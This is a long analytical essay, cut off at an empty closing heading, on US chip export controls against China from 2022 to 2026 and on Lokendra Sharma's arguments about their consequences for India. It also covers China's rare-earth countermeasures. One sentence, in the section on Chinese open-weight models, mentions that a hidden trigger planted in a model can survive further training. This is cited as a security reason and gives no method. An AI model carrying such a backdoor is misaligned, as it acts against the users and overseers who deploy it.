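# Lokendra Sharma on US Chip Export Controls against China and Their Consequences for India

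## Sharma's work and the controls it responds to

Lokendra Sharma, an Indian researcher on technology and international politics, is a staff research analyst in the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. He also writes a weekly newsletter, *Beyond Citations*. As a doctoral candidate at the National Institute of Advanced Studies, also in Bengaluru, he studied technology in international politics, mainly in cyberspace. Much of his recent commentary is about how India is affected when the United States and China withhold technology from each other. He argues that their contest restricts developing countries as well as the countries it targets, and that India should respond with open technology and international collaboration instead of self-sufficiency.

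Most of this work is short, and he wrote much of it with colleagues. He and Pranay Kotasthane, who chairs the programme, published an article on supply chains in *The Hindu* in October 2024. *Towards techno-strategic autonomy*, a longer essay the two wrote later, proposes an "Open Technology Maitri", an initiative to spread open technology in developing countries. *In the face of Washington’s tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, by Sharma and Prasad, argues for collaboration over autarky. Avinash Shet and Sharma also ran a public survey on India's technology choices, the Takshashila Institution's *Technopolitik* (2025). Sharma alone wrote *How China is Flipping the Supply Chain Warfare Script* (CFO India, 2025). "Supply chain warfare" is his term for major powers restricting flows of technology and materials to gain dominance.

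A related essay in India's World, *Heads you win, tails I lose*, extends the argument to a thaw between Washington and Beijing. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page lists the essay without an author, so its claims cannot safely be attributed to Sharma. Amit Kumar and Ashwin Prasad wrote "A Silicon Curtain", which the Takshashila Institution published on the US chip controls. In *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, Kotasthane (2026) discusses the sale of AI chips from an Indian standpoint.

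Sharma describes the controls in only a few sentences of the CFO India article. He starts with the American campaign against the Chinese telecom firms Huawei and ZTE, and treats the limits on Nvidia's chips as the same conflict spreading to a new sector. The rules are far more intricate than his account, and their details matter for his argument because whether a control aimed at China also affects India depends on which goods it covers, whose goods it applies to and which destinations it names.

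### Why a few countries can withhold advanced chips

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires the seller to get a licence first. The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of them at a time, and people in the field call this processing power "compute". A country that cannot buy the best GPUs can still build AI systems, but it needs more chips, electricity and time to get the same result.

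No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones with specialised software, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. Other suppliers provide memory, chemicals and packaging, the step that joins several chips into one working unit.

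A government with authority over one hard-to-replace step can therefore hold up the whole chain. *A Seismic Shift*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis of the 2022 rules, cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. The country would also have to do without foreign equipment and expertise. Taiwan and South Korea became leading chipmakers by buying both from abroad, and their factories still rely on foreign suppliers' staff working on site.

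### The US rules from 2022 to 2024

The United States began by targeting individual companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may sell controlled items only with a licence. In 2020 it also applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so US controls now covered any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the company.

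Companies can still export goods that require a licence if officials approve. Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials reportedly approved over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, moved from companies to the country as a whole. The new rules had four main parts:

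- **Chips.** Exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced chips for AI and supercomputing.
- **Tools.** Licence applications for advanced chipmaking equipment faced a presumption of denial, so officials would normally refuse them. As CSIS set out, the line for logic chips, the kind that does the calculating, ran at 14 to 16 nanometres. The figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer. Separate lines applied to two kinds of memory chip.
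- **People.** American engineers and scientists could no longer help China make advanced chips, even with tools that no export control covered.
- **Foreign-made goods.** BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, so that a company outside the United States needed an American licence to sell China designated chips made with American technology.

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, explained the controls by saying that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of chip generations ahead, on what he called a "sliding scale", but would now keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls immediately affected foreign firms as well as American ones. ASML reportedly told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and at least 43 senior executives in Chinese chip firms had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship or residence. TSMC, Samsung and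 SK Hynix obtained one-year licences to keep their Chinese operations going.

Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 and H100 freely in China, so within weeks it adapted by making variants for that market, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by requiring licences for chips that fell just below the 2022 limits. It also extended some licence requirements worldwide to any buyer that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent company was. This stopped Chinese firms from avoiding those requirements by ordering through subsidiaries in third countries.

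The third large package came on 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Wire China's *Biden's Legacy on U.S.-China Tech Competition and the Challenges Facing Trump* (2024) reported that one official compared it to a "grenade over your shoulder". BIS now controlled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor beside it in an AI chip. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted some tools used for both old and new generations of chips. It exempted countries whose own controls matched American policy, which gave allies a reason to legislate.

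US sales of chipmaking equipment to China continued even after three rounds of export controls. The Congressional Research Service puts direct US exports of this equipment to China at $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries.

### How the performance threshold works

The October 2023 rule is based on a measure called total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles). A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones each second gets the same score either way, so a designer gains no advantage by quoting its speed at low precision.

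A score of 4,800 or more is enough on its own to put a data-centre chip under control. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the A100 and H100 and the widely reported figure for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Calculation | Score | 4,800 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | Yes |
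| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | No |

The 2022 rule had combined the same score with a second test, a chip-to-chip link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 kept the A100's score of 4,992 but had a link speed of only 400, so the rule did not cover it. In 2023 BIS dropped the link test, which brought the A800 under control.

BIS also added a lower band for weaker chips, based on both the score and performance density, which is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip falls in this band if it has a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has an area of about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of about 2.9. It falls 32 points short of the score in the first test and about 0.3 short of the density in the second, and Nvidia had plainly designed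 it around the rule.

By this measure the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's power, but the comparison understates its usefulness. BIS had chosen to regulate processing performance, which does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. Much of inference, the running of a finished model, depends on that rate. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a modified H100 optimised for memory bandwidth and inference.

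### The H20 and H200 decisions

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers and put India in the middle one. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May. The new administration at first tightened the rules on China, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, which in practice halted sales.

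Washington reversed course after three months. According to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, Nvidia announced on 15 July that the US government would let H20 sales resume. AMD received similar news about its MI308 chip. In August BIS approved sales of both chips on the condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. This raised a legal question, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Some former officials objected that Washington, which had previously refused to bargain over national security controls, now seemed to be trading them for revenue and trade concessions.

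Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the H20 licences as an attempt to return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. The administration hoped to keep China dependent on American technology by selling it chips some way behind the best. Rhodium doubted this could work because Beijing was by then committed to self-reliance.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Thondup (2025), in *Nvidia*, called the decision a strategic blunder that would strengthen China's AI at America's expense. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so its score is also about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. On 13 January 2026 BIS issued a rule for the H200 and equivalent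 chips, which *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips* examines. Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained excluded.

By early 2026, China could obtain, under licence, a chip well above the limit BIS set in 2023, but the controls on advanced chipmaking tools, high-bandwidth memory and help from Americans remained in place. The policy on finished chips had changed three times between April 2025 and January 2026, so the position at the start of the year is a poor guide to the exact licence terms in December.

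### The Dutch and Japanese measures

American officials admitted in 2022 that their controls would become less effective if other countries kept selling to China. Japan and the Netherlands mattered most, because their companies make chipmaking equipment that a Chinese factory could buy instead of American machines. The Biden administration negotiated with both governments, and in 2023 both brought their controls on such equipment closer to the American ones.

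The US rules name China as a destination, while the Dutch and Japanese rules list types of equipment, name no target country and let the licensing authority decide which exports to allow. In *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls*, Bhandari (2023) concluded that this equipment would probably need a licence for every destination, including India. Konark Bhandari is a fellow at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and his reading is independent of Sharma's work.

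Bhandari also explains why India should not expect to gain from export controls the way some countries gained from the US-China tariff war. Tariffs on Chinese goods make a factory in Vietnam more competitive, but export controls block access to advanced chips and machines that usually have no substitute, so third countries have nothing to sell in their place. He adds that licensing officials could become more wary of Indian buyers because of reports that sanctioned Russian entities had routed microchips through India.

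The practical burden on India is probably modest so far. Exports that need a licence can still be approved, and the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt their rules with India in mind. India's first large chip factory, which Tata Electronics and Taiwan's Powerchip plan to build at Dholera in Gujarat, will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, which are much less advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre threshold in the US rules. The burden would grow if India moved to making more advanced chips.

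Licensing also delays exports that are eventually approved. Mittal (2026), in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, reports that BIS is short of resources, seems to be putting much of its capacity into enforcement, and appears to have become slower at approving routine technology licences for partners such as India. She proposes wider use of "validated end-user" status, which lets a vetted buyer receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment.

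## How controls aimed at China restrict India

Slow licensing alone would be weak support for Sharma's claim that the US-China contest restricts India. His main evidence is the AI diffusion framework, which set numerical limits on the advanced chips India could buy. He and Ashwin Prasad discussed it in their 2025 essay for India's World. Their argument has four steps:

1. The United States puts its own technological lead ahead of empowering its partners.
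2. Its contest with China may therefore further restrict India and other developing countries.
3. The framework did this to India, placing it in "tier 2" with quotas, licences and authorisation requests, even though the two countries were growing closer strategically.
4. Washington therefore cannot be India's sole, reliable technology partner.

Sharma and Prasad also cite American threats of tariffs on iPhones made in India as further evidence that Washington is unpredictable, though the threats are unrelated to chips. They wrote after the Trump administration had dropped the framework, and predicted that similar controls would return in other forms, such as security functions built into the chips themselves (on-chip controls).

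### What the framework allowed

BIS issued the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required licences worldwide for exports of advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, could buy the chips without limit, while adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy them at all. India was in the middle group, which had about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

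Buyers in this middle tier had four main ways to get chips. The numbers, given in H100s or the equivalent, come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and from the Takshashila Institution, where Sahu and Rao (2025) analysed the rule in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Counted against India's quota? |
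|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Any company, for uses short of frontier AI | About 1,700 a year per company | No |
| Ordinary licence | Companies without validated status | 50,000 for the whole country to 2027, or 100,000 if New Delhi signed an agreement with Washington | Yes |
| National validated end user | Vetted companies from most of the world, including India | 100,000 per company by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 | No |
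| Universal validated end user | Vetted companies from the United States and close allies | 7% of the company's worldwide AI compute in any one tier 2 country | No |

The limits applied to total processing performance. Each H100 counted as 15,824, so 1,700 of them came to about 26.9 million. More powerful chips used up an allowance faster. Sahu and Rao estimate that a company entitled to 100,000 H100s could have deployed only about 43,500 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

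BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that each validated company had its own allocation, separate from the country's quota of 50,000. The quota was therefore not a ceiling on India as a whole, though commentators often described it as one. To be validated, a company had to meet FedRAMP High, a strict US government standard for cloud security, follow physical-security rules in line with those of the US Defense Department, and make its supply chain independent of countries such as China. Sahu and Rao thought Washington was unlikely to approve any Indian company without assurances from New Delhi.

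### Three Indian buyers

A start-up that wanted 1,000 H100s could have used the small-order exemption, which required no licence and did not count against India's quota. At the columnist Ajay Shah's figure of about $25,000 a chip, the order would cost $25 million, which is already large for a start-up. The exemption's limit of 1,700 H100s equals roughly 740 of the newer B200s, so an order for 1,000 B200s would have exceeded it.

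The rule would have most affected a firm that wanted 5,000 H100s. The firm could have applied for an ordinary licence, but its order would have used a tenth of India's three-year quota, and BIS granted these licences first come, first served. National validated status would have let it buy far more chips than it needed, but it would have had to complete the security work and wait for approval. It could also have bought 1,700 chips a year under the exemption and reached 5,100 in the third year, when the first batch would have been ageing. Each route would have allowed the purchase but made it slower or less certain than the same purchase by a Japanese competitor.

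An American cloud company building in India would have sought universal status, which would have let it put up to 7% of its chips there. A company with a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in India, and it would have needed about 1.4 million worldwide to put 100,000 there. BIS also let companies from allied countries apply for national status, with certain limitations, so the 7% limit may not have been final. For the largest cloud companies, the framework mainly limited how much of their expansion they could concentrate in India.

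The burden therefore fell mainly on mid-sized Indian data-centre operators. Sahu and Rao note that smaller operators would have struggled to meet security standards that are routine for American cloud companies.

### How much the framework mattered

Kotasthane was much less alarmed by the rule, saying it did "not seem to be a big deal" (Takshashila Institution, *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*). He thought India's absence from the group of trusted allies mattered more, and attributed it to probable leaks of chips to Russia.

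In *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, a column for Business Standard, Shah argues on economic grounds that the restrictions have little effect on India. India exported $341 billion of services in 2023–24, and much of this work is done by Indian staff who log into foreign clients' systems, which run on chips abroad. Indian firms could still rent servers in other countries, import chips below the 1,700 threshold and buy the weaker H20 for inference. The rule affected large data centres for training models, and Shah considers India largely absent from that field.

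Shah's argument is convincing about export earnings, but Sharma and Prasad are concerned with dependence. An Indian company that rents a server in Virginia can use it only as long as American rules allow. Shah also treats the 100,000-chip allowance as a limit on all Indian data-centre firms combined, but BIS gave it to each validated company, so the rule was looser on this point than he thought.

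The judgement that the effect would be small also depended on how few chips India was then buying. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for subsidised compute, aimed for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs. By February 2026 it had secured about 38,000, according to Business Today, and the head of the data-centre company Yotta put India's imports at 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year. At that rate, India would import 60,000 to 75,000 in three years, more than the basic country quota. Some of those chips are weaker than an H100, and others would have come in under the exemption or through validated firms, so a shortage was far from certain. But by 2027 the quota could well have mattered to companies without validated status.

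BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. India therefore faced only the prospect of quotas and licences, for four months, and Sharma and Prasad overstate what happened when they write that it "was forced to contend with" them.

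Their claim about American priorities is better supported. In the framework, BIS cited a 2018 law that ties national security to American leadership in science and technology, and the White House said the rules would spread chips "while keeping frontier training", the building of the most advanced models, "at home". But the White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the Trump administration has promoted sales more actively. In April 2026, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited American companies to form consortia and offer complete AI systems to foreign partners. Because Washington wants to lead, it has a reason to supply India as a customer. This aim conflicts with India's interests mainly where India wants to train frontier models itself.

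China was also only part of the reason for India's ranking. Shah mentions reports that an Indian company bought 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and resold them to Russia for $300 million. (That is more than ten times the price per chip Shah gives, so the reports probably counted servers with several chips each.) If such leaks kept India out of the top tier, as Kotasthane suspected, better enforcement in India could have improved its ranking. Sharma and Prasad leave this out when they describe India as caught in a contest between other countries.

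Their conclusion is modest enough to survive these objections. Relying on a single supplier is unwise even if India suffered no shortage, because one US administration could set a quota in its last week and the next could withdraw it four months later, with India having no say in either decision. But the episode did not give India another source of equally good chips, so diversifying can reduce its dependence only slowly.

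### Whether the controls came back

In another Takshashila article, *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, Prasad, Reddy and Panicker made the same prediction about new forms of control, arguing after the rescission that controls on AI would probably persist. The two forecasts are not independent, because Prasad is an author of both pieces.

On-chip controls have come closer to law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Secretary must, within a year of enactment, require a security mechanism on covered chips exported "to or within a foreign country". This wording covers India as well as countries that Washington suspects of smuggling.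 In mid-November, legislators were considering this and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill.

The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a declaration by the company or a "ping", in which the chip answers a signal from a server. The delay before the answer arrives puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing.

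A location check would burden India much less than a quota, since it would not limit how many chips the country could buy. It might even help Indian buyers by giving American officials a reason to trust them. The essay correctly predicted that lawmakers would pursue on-chip controls, but the measure closest to passing would track chips without rationing them.

A new BIS rule is stronger evidence for the prediction. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the diffusion framework, which had gone unenforced for eighteen months. One of two new controls described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American parent companies are exempt. India is not on the list,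 but the rule confirms Sharma and Prasad's broader point that measures against China can restrict developing countries. If BIS added India, local firms would need licences, while American cloud companies with sites in India could largely carry on.

The other control applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by using chips remotely in third countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or only about 758 H100s at 15,824 per chip. Linked data centres count together. The licence requirement also applies when an operator reassigns existing chips to such customers. Operators that served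 them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

India can still buy the chips, but its data centres now need American permission to rent them to Chinese companies on any large scale. Indian operators could lose business as a result. Three weeks before the rule appeared, Rhodium Group observed in *Hyperscaler Heaven?* that Chinese AI developers were short of compute and would be keen to rent India's spare capacity, as long as American controls left remote access open.

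### India's access to chips and models in late 2026

The United States and India addressed GPUs in their interim trade agreement of February 2026. Their joint statement refers to "significantly increasing trade in technology products, including GPUs", but it changed no export rule. Business Today reported that India faced no American limits on advanced AI chips at the time, and quoted an analyst who called the statement a confidence-building signal without legal force. A later administration could reverse the policy.

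Supply has grown since then. By October, fourteen companies had won bids to provide GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that they were likely to also sell capacity abroad. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion in commitments to Indian data centres over the past year, but finds that existing compute is severely underused domestically despite subsidised prices. American chip controls are therefore not the main obstacle for most Indian users at present. The head of Yotta, which sells access to GPUs and so has an interest in higher demand, argues that India will eventually need millions of them.

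Access to AI models has proved less secure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' use of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, raised the matter with American officials and said afterwards, "we can't have abrupt cut-offs". He said there was an understanding that access would not be a problem for trusted partners. The order supports Sharma and Prasad's case better than the diffusion framework does, because it was more than a proposal and led the Indian government itself to question whether the United States was a reliable source.

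American investment in Indian data centres is also open to political pressure. In November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres overseas. Outlook India asked in *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) whether the tax could hit a $160 billion Indian pipeline that includes projects by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Such a tax could reduce the compute available in India even without export controls.

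## Whether US-China rivalry or rapprochement serves India

China also withholds goods that India needs, and in 2025 its controls did more visible damage to Indian industry than any American chip rule had done. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, the unsigned essay in India’s World, considers both countries' controls and then what would follow if Washington and Beijing made peace. It concludes that India loses either way:

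1. Powers that compete for technological supremacy restrict flows of technology and materials, as they did with nuclear and space technology during the Cold War.
2. The restrictions also reach third countries. The AI diffusion framework and China's rare-earth controls both affected India.
3. If the two powers reconcile, Washington has less reason to court China's neighbours.
4. This would probably slow "China+1", the movement of companies to add factories outside China, which has benefited India and Vietnam.
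5. Neither outcome therefore serves India unless it aligns fully with one bloc, which would be against its long-term strategic interests.

Sharma has made the argument about rivalry under his own name. He gave a talk on it on 19 June 2026 (IIIT-Bangalore, *Discussion on Geopolitical Turbulence and Open Technology Flows*, 2026), and *India has Leverage Against the US and China* (Sharma and Kotasthane, 2026) describes India as "caught in the crossfire". The argument about rapprochement comes from the unsigned essay. In the abstract of his talk (IIIT-Bangalore, *Geopolitical turbulence and supply chains*), Sharma attributes the current thaw to the peculiarities of Trump's dealings with Beijing and says intense rivalry may return because the competition is structural.

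### Gains and losses in each case

The essay judges rivalry by India's access to technology and materials, but rapprochement by American interest and investment in India. Applying both measures to both cases gives a more mixed result.

| | Access to technology and materials | American interest and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Worse, because both powers restrict exports | Better, because Washington courts China's neighbours and companies add factories outside China |
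| Rapprochement | Better, if both powers relax their controls | Worse, for the opposite reasons |

The essay accepts that China+1 benefits India, but it does not compare the size of the gains and losses. Rivalry and rapprochement could both be worse for India than the open trade of earlier decades, but one is still likely to be better than the other, and the essay gives no way to tell which.

The exception for full alignment is also doubtful. It holds for American chips, which close allies could have bought freely under the diffusion framework. But China's rare-earth controls disrupted factories in the United States and Europe, and the June 2026 American order on Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies. *The New Great-Power Squeeze*, an essay in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, explains why picking a side does not solve the problem. The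 United States can coerce other countries through the dollar, payments and high-end technology, while China can do so through minerals and manufacturing, so a country that joined the American bloc would still need Chinese magnets.

This makes the case against alignment stronger than the essay does. But Sharma's position is not strictly neutral. The Takshashila Institution's *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion* (2026), which he wrote with four colleagues, calls reliance on either power for critical supply chains an unacceptable risk to sovereignty. It still recommends that India keep tilting towards the West for capital, markets and technology, and deal with China tactically.

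### China's countermeasures

China passed an export control law in 2020 and from 2023 restricted exports of gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, materials used in chips, batteries and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export several rare earths, a group of metals needed for the magnets in electric motors. (Sharma's article for CFO India mistakenly dates these controls to April 2024.) In October 2025 it claimed authority over some foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths or depend on Chinese processing technology, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule.

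Sharma's article, "How China is Flipping the Supply Chain Warfare Script", also covers measures that keep foreign technology out of China. Chinese buyers must submit contracts with the telecom suppliers Nokia and Ericsson to a security review that can take months, and China's market regulator has used merger rules against Nvidia and Intel. Officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and cracked down on chip imports at customs. By August 2025, according to Kotasthane, Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend H20 production. Beijing was therefore refusing a chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell, partly to create demand for Chinese chips.

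Some of China's measures hit India directly. Sharma and Kotasthane list reports that China blocked exports of tunnel boring machines in late 2024, obstructed the transfer of Foxconn's equipment and staff to Indian iPhone factories in early 2025, and restricted fertiliser during the 2025 sowing season. They rightly separate these from the rare-earth controls, in which India was not the target. The Foxconn case complicates the essay's argument about rapprochement, because it means the pace of China+1 depends on Beijing as well as Washington. China can hold back engineers and machines to keep its factories, whether or not it is on good terms with the United States.

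The rare-earth controls hurt Indian manufacturing. Bajaj Auto made half as many Chetak electric scooters in July 2025 as a year earlier. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily compares how long carmakers waited for licences after April. Big American companies began to receive them in early June, suppliers to European companies later that month, and Indian companies only in late October. The newsletter attributes the differences to political ties, diplomatic pressure, each company's importance to supply chains, and Chinese worries about re-exports.

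If political weight decides who gets a licence, it matters whether India can put pressure on either power. Sharma and Kotasthane argue that it already can. They suggest India could press the United States by putting tariffs on Californian almonds or delaying the trade deal, and press China by signing a free trade agreement with Taiwan or selling more arms to China's neighbours. They concede that all of these would be bad options in normal times. A Taiwan agreement, for instance, could easily lead China to delay rare-earth licences again.

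Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump lowered tariffs, while Xi agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans again and pause rare-earth controls. China's October controls had applied to the whole world, so the pause helped India too, and on rare earths, at least, rapprochement served India better than rivalry. Sharma's essay discusses the Busan deal only as evidence that Washington was losing interest in competing with China.

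### How far the controls have limited China's compute

American officials are more likely to keep and extend controls that work, so the controls' effect on China also matters for India's access. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) argues that the controls do work. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on these policies in government, so he is partly judging his own work. He told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that China could not make logic chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale, and that its lag behind the leading manufacturers had grown from two generations in 2019 to three.

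His estimate for AI chips is starker. China's best chip had 20 per cent of the processing power of the best American one, and this would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027 if Huawei and Nvidia follow their published plans. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips, China would need 500,000 of its own at 20 per cent and 2.5 million at 4 per cent. These figures compare single chips and rely partly on company roadmaps, so they do not measure China's total compute.

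McGuire attributes the gap mainly to chipmaking tools. A Chinese factory equipped only with domestic tools could probably make chips at 90 nanometres, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. But China was still buying foreign tools. In 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold it more than $20 billion worth, far more than the direct exports that the Congressional Research Service counts. ASML sold it 90 of its second-most-advanced type of lithography machine, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

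He therefore wants much tighter controls on tools. Washington would block sales to China of any machine that can handle the 300-millimetre silicon wafers used for advanced chips, and would suspend exemptions for allies until their rules matched its own. Factories anywhere that used American tools would have to stop using Chinese ones.

India would both lose and gain from this plan, though McGuire does not discuss these effects. He says chips cannot be made without American technology, so the last rule would in practice bar the Tata-Powerchip factory at Dholera from buying cheaper Chinese equipment. But Dholera will make older types of chips, and McGuire cites a projection that China's share of these will rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027. A limit on China's tools would slow the growth of Dholera's largest competitor.

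Kotasthane takes the opposite view of chip controls in an April 2026 brief, in which he thanks Sharma for editorial comments. He accepts that China is stuck at 7 nanometres while TSMC has moved to 3, and thinks the controls may have gained the United States two or three years in leading-edge manufacturing. He also concedes that restricting top-end lithography machines might still make limited sense. But he thinks the policy fails because denying China chips does not deny it AI capability. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek made up for weaker hardware with abundant electricity, more efficient model designs and large engineering teams.

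McGuire and Kotasthane agree on most of the facts about manufacturing. They differ mainly because McGuire measures chips while Kotasthane measures models. DeepSeek is also weaker evidence than Kotasthane suggests. By his own account, it trained its well-known models on hardware equivalent to Nvidia's H800, which the 2022 rule allowed by mistake. Its success is therefore better evidence of what a skilled team can do when the controls have gaps than of what it could do with Chinese chips alone.

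Rhodium Group found in October 2026 that Chinese AI developers were short of compute, which suggests that the controls still limit them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping further controls was "very important for China", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The controls have made AI development in China slower and more expensive, but Chinese companies have still built competitive models.

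### What India gains from competing AI suppliers

Kotasthane judges the controls by their effect on India. He borrows a scheme from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that divides AI into five layers.

| Layer | India's position, according to Kotasthane |
|---|---|
| Energy | Constrained: electricity use per person is among the lowest of the major economies, and regulation slows new supply |
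| Chips | Strong in design work for foreign companies; one commercial factory and eight packaging and testing plants under construction |
| Infrastructure | About 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly a tenth of what China or the United States has |
| Models | Early: Sarvam AI released a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages in March 2026, smaller than the leading models |
| Applications | Strongest: large IT services companies that fit AI into other firms' operations |

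He calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that buys chips and models from others and builds services on them. Such a country benefits from having several suppliers. India will not use Huawei's AI chips, for security reasons, but it can use Chinese models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are free to download, because they run on any suitable hardware. Kotasthane excludes their use in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because a hidden trigger planted in a model can survive further training.

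Kotasthane argues that if the United States sells chips to China, Chinese developers will build on American technology, and the revenue will pay for American research. If it refuses, China will put more effort into its own chips, which will in time take business from American companies. India gets free Chinese models either way, but if the United States refuses to sell, India's main chip supplier grows weaker and has less commercial reason to offer reliable terms. He concludes that India should be cautious about endorsing the American policy of denial.

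A weaker Nvidia would not necessarily treat India worse, since a company shut out of China might work harder to win Indian customers. Kotasthane also assumes that Chinese companies will keep giving their models away, but they or Beijing could reverse that decision. His case for having several suppliers still holds, because a country with only one is easier to pressure.

The brief also shows that "rivalry" can mean two things. India gains when American and Chinese companies compete to sell it technology or publish better models, and it loses when their governments withhold goods. The essay in India's World is mainly about the second kind of rivalry. Abhivardhan (2026) similarly argues that the contest over chips has become more restrictive, while AI itself has become more decentralised, which gives India and other middle powers new diplomatic openings.

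### Whether rivalry brought India investment

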